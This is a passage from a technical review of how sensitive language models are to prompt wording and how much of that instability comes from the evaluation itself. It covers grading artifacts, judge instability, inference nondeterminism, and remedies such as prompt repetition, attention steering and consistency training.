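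Two other medical studies counted changed answers directly. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. Some of these will have changed from one wrong option to another, so the share that flipped between right and wrong is probably lower. Even so, a pathologist who rephrased a question could get a different reading of the same slide.

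*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared prompts for Llama 3 70B on a patient-records task and measured how often the answers changed across three paraphrases of each prompt. Prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often their answers changed, and some of the most accurate were among the unstable ones. A clinic that picks its prompt by accuracy alone may therefore choose one whose answers often change when it is reworded.

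## How much of the measured instability comes from the test itself?

A large part of the measured instability can come from the test. In one experiment, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across 12 prompts fell from 28 percentage points to half a point when the researchers changed the scoring method. Four faults can create or inflate instability: graders that reject right answers, edits that change the question, rounding differences between runs, and too few prompts or samples. These faults can also lead researchers to search the attention heads for the cause of a failure that never happened. But some instability is real. When people graded the answers by hand, whether the model was right still depended on the wording of the prompt for about a quarter of the questions.

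### Right answers that the grader rejects

Suppose the clinic's grading program accepts only the exact answer "penicillin". The model answers "penicillin" to the nurse's wording and "The record lists one allergy, to penicillin" to her colleague's. The program reports a flip, although the model found the fact both times.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the published sensitivity to prompts arises in this way. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates, and scored the results by the usual rules and again with another language model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, the school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under the usual rules, depending on the template, with a standard deviation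 of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which can't be right, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

The usual rule for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and picks the highest, without reading a written answer. If a template makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", the probability of "B" as the next token reveals little about which option the model would have gone on to name. The comparison with the judge therefore changed more than the grader, because the judge scored answers that the model had written out, and writing may also have given the model room to reason. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the usual rules recognise equal expressions in different forms and gave results about as stable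 as the judge's, so a test with good enough rules can do without a judge.

Better scoring also made the ranking of four open models more consistent across templates. The average rank correlation between two templates, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how often a grading program could not read the answer. The study used five wrappers, which are templates that surround the same question but require different forms of answer. One asked for the bare answer, one for JSON (a data format that programs can read), two for labelled lines, and one for reasoning followed by an answer. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tests five times per wrapper, which makes 140,000 answers. The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the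 spread in accuracy across the wrappers. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same kind of range for the share of answers that the program could read. Both are averages over the seven tests, in percentage points:

| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, is the most extreme case. The JSON wrapper included an instruction not to use markdown, a notation for formatting text, but 85.3% of the model's replies began with a markdown code marker. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies and marked 0.7% as correct. This is a real failure for a hospital whose software needs clean JSON, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the facts.

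Across all combinations of model, test and wrapper, accuracy and readability correlated at 0.83. After adjusting for differences between models, tests and wrappers, each ten-point drop in readability went with an 8.2-point drop in accuracy. The scoring rule explains part of this link because it counts every unreadable answer as wrong. That rule alone would produce about the same figure if the model would otherwise have been right on roughly 80% of the questions it answered unreadably. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which could easily cut off a model that had to reason before answering.

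Strict scoring can also make stored facts look lost. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions whose sample answers included explanations. The model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, then fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The researchers examined 300 questions marked correct only before fine-tuning and found that 77.3% of the new answers were too long or had the wrong format. Another language model agreed with the researchers' labels in 97.3% of cases. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90.0% of the 300 answers.

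Fine-tuning is a much larger change than a rewording, but an edit that makes a model wordier would cause the same kind of scoring error in an exact-match test. The 90% is a less clear measure of scoring error, because worked examples can help a model recall a fact as well as show it the format. Some of the 300 answers were also simply wrong.

A researcher can expose this fault by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong under each wording and reporting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Adding a second, more lenient score also helps, and more than halved the average loss in Cao and colleagues' study of reworded questions.

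### Judges with their own instability

A language model used as a judge may itself change its verdict when its instructions change. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, present their study partly as a response to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the instructions, and repeated each wording once. The cost of rewording is then

ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats of one wording

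where JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, rewording cost 18.1 points of agreement. It cost 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was factually correct, and 3.4 to 4.5 points when they chose the better of two texts.

Two other studies support this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, and the majority verdict stayed the same on eight for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) used five wordings and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 across repeats of the same prompt, but the full results average 0.40 across wordings (the paper's text gives 0.24). When judges scored an answer against a known correct one, kappa ranged from 0.20 for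 a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120b.

These findings weaken Hua and colleagues' argument less than they might seem to. Their judge only had to check whether an answer matched a known one, which is easier than rating it on a scale. They also kept the judge's instructions the same throughout a test, so rewording those instructions can't account for differences between the 12 templates. Human graders largely agreed with the judge.

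One of their own results shows the judge adding instability. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 2.0 points. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it fell to 0.5, so most of the variation seems to have come from the grading. Running a second judge on the same answers is an easy way to catch this.

### Edits that change the question

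The first version of *JudgeSense* had a different kind of error. One of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers, as if one wording asked "Is this statement correct?" and the other asked "Does this statement contain an error?". A judge that answered both correctly would say yes to one and no to the other, and the test would count it as unstable. This raised the measured disagreement for every judge, so comparing the judges would not have revealed the error. The researchers withdrew that version after review.

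For the new version, a program checks that both wordings allow the same answers and that "yes" means the same thing in each. Bellibatlu and colleagues concede that these checks can't prove that the two wordings require the same judgement. They also had language models check the 40 pairs of instructions. The models accepted every pair, but the researchers disregarded the result because the models had consulted the program that generated the pairs. No independent person or model rated them.

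Smaller shifts in meaning are harder to find. In one of Subasic and colleagues' pairs, the first question is whether a response is "understandable" and the second is whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult but intelligible reply might reasonably get a yes to the first and a no to the second. Across all their pairs, people rated how close the two versions were to being the same task at an average of 76 out of 100.

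People also change their answers when instructions change. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators considered the task unchanged. Language models lost about 0.5, compared with 0.09 for people. If people are the standard, a shift in meaning would explain about a fifth of the models' loss, but this estimate is rough because the people and the models did different tasks.

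Questions with a single factual answer should have less of this problem, because they don't require judging whether something is clear enough. Problems can still arise if an edit damages a name or if the original question was already ambiguous, like the questions about dates that Errica and colleagues found. The most direct check is to have one group of people answer the original question and another group answer the edited one. If their answers differ, the edit has changed the question. Asking people whether two questions look equivalent is a weaker check, as the annotators' lower agreement shows.

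### Rounding differences between identical runs

Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A rounding difference in a token's score can decide which of two nearly equal tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

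Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to the way servers batch requests. A server processes requests from several users together, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a test of factual recall should not count this as a flip, although an exact-match test might.

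After the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. With the new calculations, a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvement.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much chip type, number of chips and batch size affect accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of these settings and compared number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, and FP32, which keeps about seven. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations in BF16 and zero in FP32. On another set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the model's answers diverged at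 some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 tokens, which gives a small difference many chances to change the course of an answer. The two models without reasoning had standard deviations below two points on AIME'24 and below one on the larger set of mathematics problems. For an answer of one or two words, such as a drug name, rounding probably matters even less, unless two answers are almost equally likely.

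Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition changes because of the timing of parallel calculations on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation because repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result. Both agree that batch size can change the output, so a study of prompt edits has to control for batch size.

### Repeating the prompt to measure the noise

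The repeats that establish the noise floor also capture rounding differences, if they run under the same conditions as the edited prompts. Running the repeats and edited prompts in random order prevents a busy server from affecting one group more than the other. On the coherence ratings in *JudgeSense*, Llama-3-8B's ratings matched 66.8% of the time across wordings and 100% of the time when the prompt was the same, so all of the changes came from the new wording. For a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ratings matched 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% when the prompt was the same, so rewording had almost no effect beyond the model's usual noise.

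That doesn't prove that DeepSeek is insensitive to wording, because noise can also hide an effect. Suppose a judge gives a summary a 3 or a 4 with equal probability. Two runs of the same prompt agree half the time. If a rewording raises the chance of a 4 to 70%, the two wordings still agree in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50% of cases, so ΔJSS is zero even though the chance of a 4 has risen by 20 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a test in which a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Estimating the chance of each answer from many samples, as Zhang and colleagues did, would reveal the change.

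A researcher can also remove the batch effect directly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option for this in SGLang, a widely used program for running models on a server. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried a fix that takes less computation, for differences between two 16-bit formats. They recalculated the final scores in FP32 only when the top two tokens were close. Exact agreement rose by 12 to 36 points, depending on the chip, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more.

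A borderline answer can still be unstable when the output is reproducible. Repeating the original prompt would give the same answer every time, so if an extra space changed which of two nearly tied answers the model gave, the space would appear to have a strong effect.

### Too few wordings and too few answers

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how quickly the gap between the best and worst prompt grows with the number tested, using Llama-2-70B-chat. It takes the best and the worst score for each question among a number of paraphrases, then averages over the questions:

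| Paraphrases | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 52.2 | 41.0 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 45.5 |

The same model could therefore seem almost three times as unstable in a study with 11 paraphrases as in one with two. The spread can also grow with the number of paraphrases, even though it doesn't involve choosing prompts separately for each question.

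Random sampling alone can produce a sizeable spread in scores. On a test of 200 questions with one sampled answer each, a model might always give the same answer to 160 questions and have an even chance of being right on the other 40. Its accuracy would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Across ten identical prompts, the best and worst scores would differ by about five points on average, and across 30, by about 6.5. To remove this effect, a researcher can choose the best and worst prompts using one set of answers and measure the gap between them on a newly sampled set.

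The standard deviation across prompts is easier to compare between studies, because it doesn't systematically grow with their number. Hua and colleagues found that 12 prompts gave about the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100. The standard deviation also determines how many prompts an estimate of average accuracy needs. By the usual formula, with a standard deviation of s and a permitted error of e, a 95% confidence interval requires about

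n = (1.96 · s / e)²

prompts. For an error of two points and a standard deviation of five, that comes to 24. With Gemma's 28 points under the usual scoring rules, it would be about 750. With the 0.5 points under the judge, one prompt would do. Correcting the scoring can thus save far more work than any clever way of choosing prompts.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for estimating from the data how many prompts are needed, and reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still sensitive to the prompt. Comparing models may take more prompts than scoring a single model. *State of What Art?* (2024) used about 6.7 million answers and found that rankings based on one instruction template were unreliable on many tasks. Rankings from different templates agreed only slightly to moderately on ten tasks, and strongly on just two.

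*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) needs fewer model answers because it tests only some combinations of prompt and question and estimates the rest. On MMLU, 200 answers are 0.88% of the full set. The simplest version of the method gives each prompt and each question a single level of difficulty. That is enough to estimate how accuracy varies between prompts, but it can't represent a wording that helps with one question and hurts with another. Checking whether rewording affects the answer to the allergy question still requires testing that question.

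A small test can also miss a real effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest change that each of their 87 usable comparisons could reliably detect. The measured change was smaller than that in 36 of them, so those results can't distinguish a stable judge from a moderately unstable one.

### What remains after the checks

The best evidence that some instability is real comes from Hua and colleagues' human graders. For each of the six sets of questions, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions. Hua and colleagues consider this minimal, but it might matter to a nurse who gets only one answer. On ARC-Challenge, the result changed for 14% of the questions under at least one template, but Gemma's accuracy hardly varied because the gains and losses nearly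 cancelled out.

On SimpleQA, which tests stored recall, 88% of results were consistent, compared with 66% on NarrativeQA, whose questions about long stories come closest to testing context recall. The SimpleQA figure may be too high, since a fact that the model never knew counts as a consistent result. However, Hua and colleagues report no repeats of identical prompts in this check, so rounding may have caused some of the flips and made the results look less consistent. Zhang and colleagues corrected for noise and still found a change of 1.8 to 9.6 points in the chance of a right answer on SimpleQA, although they added long nonsense texts instead of rewording the questions.

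Several of the largest published spreads have not passed all of these checks. Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o with a text pattern and their open models from answer probabilities, as in the test that gave Gemma its standard deviation of 28 points. Sclar and colleagues' 76-point spread is an extreme, about ten times their median. Mehta's 76.3 points for Phi-4 mostly measure whether a program could read the reply. Among the context recall results, Llama-3.1-8B's range of 0% to 95% on the lookup task most needs a check. Reading its answers under the worst separator would show whether the model returned the wrong value or gave the right one in a form that the scoring missed.

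## What makes recall more stable?

Many remedies raise average accuracy, but few studies have measured whether they also make answers depend less on wording. Training produced the clearest reduction, cutting the share of answers that changed after a rewording from 14.6% to 4.4% in a medical model that answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays. However, training for stability may also teach a model to ignore small edits that change the meaning, such as an added "not". Voting over several wordings should help too, but it requires more computation. Researchers have tested changes to attention mostly on long prompts, without comparing wordings.

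### Repeating the prompt

If a prompt gives the record first and the question last, the record's vectors can't depend on the question, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) address this by sending the whole prompt twice. Every token of the record in the second copy can then attend to the question in the first, so the key at "penicillin" can reflect that the question is about allergies.

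Researchers tested prompt repetition on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, without reasoning. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce about as many losses as wins. The gains were especially large on two tasks designed to show the benefit. In one, the model had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length can't explain the gains.

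In the study's multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it, so repetition may narrow the gap between two layouts with the same meaning. The study did not measure variation between wordings.

In the toy model of the softmax, repeating a long record leaves the fact's total weight unchanged, because it doubles both the fact and its competitors. Restating only the fact, next to the question, doubles its weight relative to the competitors. With 1,000 competitors and a margin of 6.9, that raises the fact's share of the total weight from 0.50 to about 0.67 and the chance of a right answer from 0.73 to 0.93. But a clinic can restate the fact only if it has already been found, as happens when a model recites the evidence before answering.

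Repeating only the question seems to help less, though the evidence is mixed. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that it neither improved nor harmed results on three question-answering datasets, but Leviathan and colleagues cite another study in which rereading the question improved reasoning.

Repeating the prompt rarely slowed the answers, because models process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Anthropic's models did slow down on very long prompts. Repetition also doubles the prompt's length, so the longest prompts may no longer fit in the context window. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped in only five of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating the question, so models that reason by default may gain little.

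### Voting over several wordings

A system can also prompt a model with several wordings of the same question and take the most common answer. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), describes an earlier method of this kind, Ask Me Anything, which turns each input into several questions and combines the answers. This method outperformed a single hand-tuned prompt.

The clinic's five wordings from the discussion of spread have chances of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40 of getting a right answer. If the failures are independent, a majority of the five answers is right 99.8% of the time, better than the best wording alone. But if every wording has only a 40% chance, the majority is right just 32% of the time, so voting makes the wrong answer more stable. The failures also may not be independent. If all five wordings draw the model's attention to the same misleading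 line, five votes are little better than one.

Voting removes the influence of the user's wording only if the system uses the same set of wordings every time. If another model writes the paraphrases from what the nurse typed, her wording can still affect the result. The clinic also pays for five answers instead of one. The instability returns when the voting stops, because voting doesn't change the model.

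Choosing one good wording for all questions would take less compute, but Sadrieh's results suggest that it would remove less than half of the problem. On average across 11 tests, the gap between the best and worst wording overall was only 46% as large as the gap when the best and worst wordings were picked separately for each question. The rest of the gap arose because different questions had different best and worst wordings.

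### Steering attention during the answer

Other methods keep the prompt the same and change the attention weights while the model answers. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced one called PASTA, short for post-hoc attention steering. The user marks the part of the prompt that matters. In a selected group of heads, PASTA divides the weights of all other tokens by a fixed factor β, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1 again. This has the same effect as adding ln β to the attention scores of the marked tokens. The drawback is that the nurse would have to know where the allergy line is.

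Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, use the model's own heads to find the tokens. Their method, DySCO, works as follows:

1. Before use, choose the heads. A detector adds up the attention that each head directs from the question to the passage with the answer, and keeps the top 1% to 2% of heads.
2. Before each new token of the answer, run the model up to its middle layers, where these heads are, and average their attention weights. The result is a relevance value for every earlier token. To keep the values steady, DySCO mixes 60% of the new value with 40% of the previous one.
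3. Select the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% or 97.5% of the total relevance, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
4. Add ln β to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, with β set to 2 or 2.5. Then run the whole model to produce the next token.

The method builds on an experiment in which a model had to find a four-step route using a list of up to about 2,000 one-way connections between cities. As the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the chosen heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but the attention it received dropped sharply, as expected from the softmax when the number of competitors grows.

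Ye and colleagues compared DySCO with simply sharpening the softmax for all tokens, at a temperature between 0.85 and 0.975. All scores are percentages:

| Test | Model | Unchanged | All scores sharpened | DySCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B | 19 | 25 | 33 |
| Routes, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-32B | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| Routes, 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-32B | 21 | 19 | 33 |
| HotpotQA, 128,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 51 | 52 |
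| Multiple choice, 128,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 56 | 62 |

A boost of ln 2 raises the fact's margin over unselected tokens by 0.69, but it doesn't change the margin over a competitor that DySCO also selects, such as a relative's allergy. DySCO nevertheless helped on a test that asks for one conversation among many similar ones, raising Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points at 128,000 tokens. In one example, the model had to reproduce the last of four essays on the same topic from its prompt. It reproduced the third essay without DySCO and the correct one with it.

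DySCO needs no training, but it makes the model generate text about 1.7 times more slowly. Total computation rises by only a few percent when the prompt is very long, because most of the computation goes into processing the prompt. DySCO helped most when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long texts.

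Ye and colleagues did not reword any questions, so it is unknown whether DySCO reduces flips. The relevance values come from heads whose queries depend on the question, so a rewording that shifts those heads' attention to the wrong tokens could change which tokens DySCO boosts.

### What happens when the boost goes to the wrong tokens

If the boost goes to all the competitors but not to the fact, it halves the fact's odds at β = 2. In the toy model with a margin of 6.9, the fact's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.33 and the chance of a right answer falls from 0.73 to 0.34. Real models can follow such a boost, as Llama did when experimenters forced its attention onto a poem's title.

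The closest test of DySCO itself replaced the chosen heads with random ones. The score on 16,000-token routes was 20%, almost the same as without DySCO. On LongBench v2 it was 47.0%, between the unmodified model's 43.4% and DySCO's 51.2%. Poor selection lost much of the benefit but did no visible harm. Ye and colleagues suggest that random heads still pick up weak signals about where the answer is. The selection can also include thousands of tokens, so it may often contain the fact by luck, and leaving the fact out on purpose would be a harsher test.

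The relevant tokens also change as the answer proceeds. Selecting tokens once and keeping them fixed lowered the score on the routes from 33% to 23%. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that different heads copy different parts of a fact. Raising β, the strength of the boost, from 2.5 to 3.5 lowered the score on similar conversations from 19.6 to 18.1, which was still above the 16.1 without DySCO.

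### Training the retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki trained a model to prefer its normal answers over those it gave with its retrieval heads masked. They generated both kinds of answer for about 294,000 user requests. On HELMET, a collection of seven kinds of long-prompt task, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. The same training with an equal number of other heads masked raised it to 47.2, so about 1.5 of the 2.3 points depended on choosing retrieval heads.

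Plain context recall hardly changed. The score on HELMET's artificial recall tasks rose from 95.1 to 95.4, while masking other heads gave 96.7. The training had a clearer effect on ranking passages by relevance (13.7 to 18.2) and on citing sources (3.1 to 5.3). Qwen3-8B gained only 0.5 to 1.4 points, and at 128,000 tokens masking random heads worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the trained models depended less on wording.

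### Training on many wordings

A more direct approach is to train on several wordings of each instruction. In a thesis, Sadrieh trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters this way on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Sadrieh measured stability by how much the score on each question varied across wordings, counting only questions that the model solved under at least one wording.

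Mixing the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but according to the thesis, it doesn't reliably reduce variation. However, in a separate test with the two smallest models, variation fell as the number of training wordings grew.

Sadrieh attributes the limited benefit to the wordings interfering with each other during training. For each wording, training calculates an adjustment to every weight. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings led to opposite adjustments for 57% of the weights, and averaging the adjustments reduced their size by about a fifth. Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

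This roughly halved the variation in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. Llama lost some accuracy, but Qwen did not. The method needs more memory because the computer has to store a separate set of adjustments for each wording. The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh had trained with LoRA. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small number of added ones. The thesis attributes the lost advantage to LoRA, but model size and training method changed together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

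Less varied answers are not always more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the model trained on mixed wordings gave especially varied answers. The Prompt-TIES model answered four of them the same way under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong. The comparison favors Prompt-TIES, because the questions were chosen for the other model's varied answers, and a different model's answers to them would probably vary less. None of the 11 tests is about recalling facts.

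### Training for consistent answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, to give the same answer to paraphrases. Before this training, when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), the model was almost certain that the answer was yes. When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it leaned slightly towards no.

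They trained it with LoRA on 500 pairs of paraphrased yes-or-no questions, using the loss

loss = D + λ · E

where D measures how far apart the yes-or-no probabilities for the two wordings are, E penalises wrong answers to either wording, and λ was 1. D is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. On 158 new questions about chest X-rays, the number of flips fell from 23 to 7. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions, which is not statistically significant. But a test of this size can't rule out a loss of several points.

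The training partly carried over to X-rays from another hospital collection. On a set of 250 questions, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. This is direct evidence of less variation between wordings, but the questions were about images and had yes-or-no answers, so the result may not apply to finding a drug name in a long record. The method also needs training questions with known answers.

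Gains from consistency training on one model don't always carry over to others. Sadrieh tested a similar method that penalises differences between the outputs for different wordings. It gave the best results of any method on Llama-3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than one of the baselines trained on a single wording.

Sadanandan and Behzadan located part of the problem in layer 17, where one internal feature responded differently to some paraphrases, so they trained layers 15 to 19 in their main experiment. In a later comparison, training layers 0 to 10 made the model's confidence even more stable across wordings. The best layers to train may therefore differ from the layer where a disturbance is visible.

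### Redesigning attention

*Differential Transformer* (2024) changes the attention calculation itself. Each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

weights = softmax(scores₁) − λ · softmax(scores₂)

The model learns λ during training. Suppose the first set gives the fact 0.27 and its competitors 0.73 in total, while the second gives them 0.05 and 0.95. With λ = 0.7, subtracting λ times the second set from the first leaves 0.235 for the fact and 0.065 for the competitors, so the fact's share rises from 27% to 78%. The subtraction cancels attention that both sets give to the same irrelevant tokens, but it does not remove a disturbance that an edit causes in only one set.

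The paper reports that accuracy with this design depended less on the order of the worked examples in a prompt than accuracy with an ordinary transformer did. This is a reduction in variation and not just a higher average, but reordering examples is different from rewording a question. A model also has to be trained with the design, so a clinic can't simply add it to the model it already uses.

Another proposal is to multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, as in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025). In the toy model with n competitors and a factor of c · ln n, the weight on the fact becomes

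p = 1 / (1 + n^(1 − cΔ))

If cΔ is greater than 1, adding competitors increases the fact's weight. At cΔ = 1.5, the weight is 0.97 with 1,000 competitors and 0.99 with 10,000. If cΔ is below 1, the weight still falls as the prompt grows. At the threshold, cΔ = 1, the weight changes by c · ln(n) / 4 per unit of margin. This slope is steeper in longer prompts, so an edit to a prompt near the threshold could have a larger effect than before. This kind of scaling may raise average accuracy while making recall on some questions more sensitive to small edits.

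Ye and colleagues tested a simpler form of sharpening on models that were already trained, with mixed results. It improved Llama's performance on HotpotQA but worsened it on multiple-choice questions. Llama's average across the four long-prompt recall tests rose only from 40.3 to 40.4 with sharpening, compared with 42.8 with DySCO.

### When a model ignores too much

Sadanandan and Behzadan first tried training for consistency alone, without the penalty for wrong answers. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. Paraphrasing a question therefore never changed the answer, which satisfied the training objective perfectly, but accuracy fell to chance.

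A less extreme version of this failure would be harder to notice. "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) and "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" look similar but need opposite answers. A model trained to treat similar questions alike might give both the same answer. In the allergy example, it might answer "Which drugs is this patient not allergic to?" with "penicillin".

Models already overlook some changes of meaning without any such training. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 change 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode one word at a time, for example from "max" to "min", so that the old solution should no longer work. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote programs for the changed problems, and the researchers ran them on the original tests. When the problem kept its original function name,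 46% of the programs still passed, which suggests that the models had solved the old problem. Versions of the models built for reasoning did no better.

The models seem to have relied partly on recognising familiar problems. Replacing the descriptive function name with a neutral one lowered the share that passed from 46% to 34%. With the name in place, 85% of programs passed the original tests even when much of the problem's text was missing. (The paper says that up to 90% was missing, but it also describes removing 10% of the remaining text ten times, which would leave about 35%.)

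The 46% is a rough estimate of how often the models overlooked the change. The old solution may still be correct for some changed problems, and a program can fail the original tests because it is faulty rather than because the model noticed the edit. Even without edits, the models failed 8% to 15% of the problems. Keeping the old function name also made some prompts contradictory, since the name could still refer to a maximum when the text asked for a minimum.

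Ismailov and Asanova recommend rewarding models both for keeping their answers under harmless edits and for responding to edits that change the task. A clinic could test for both by writing two edits of each question, one that keeps the meaning and one that reverses it. A model that always answers "penicillin" would never change its answer on the first set but would fail the second.
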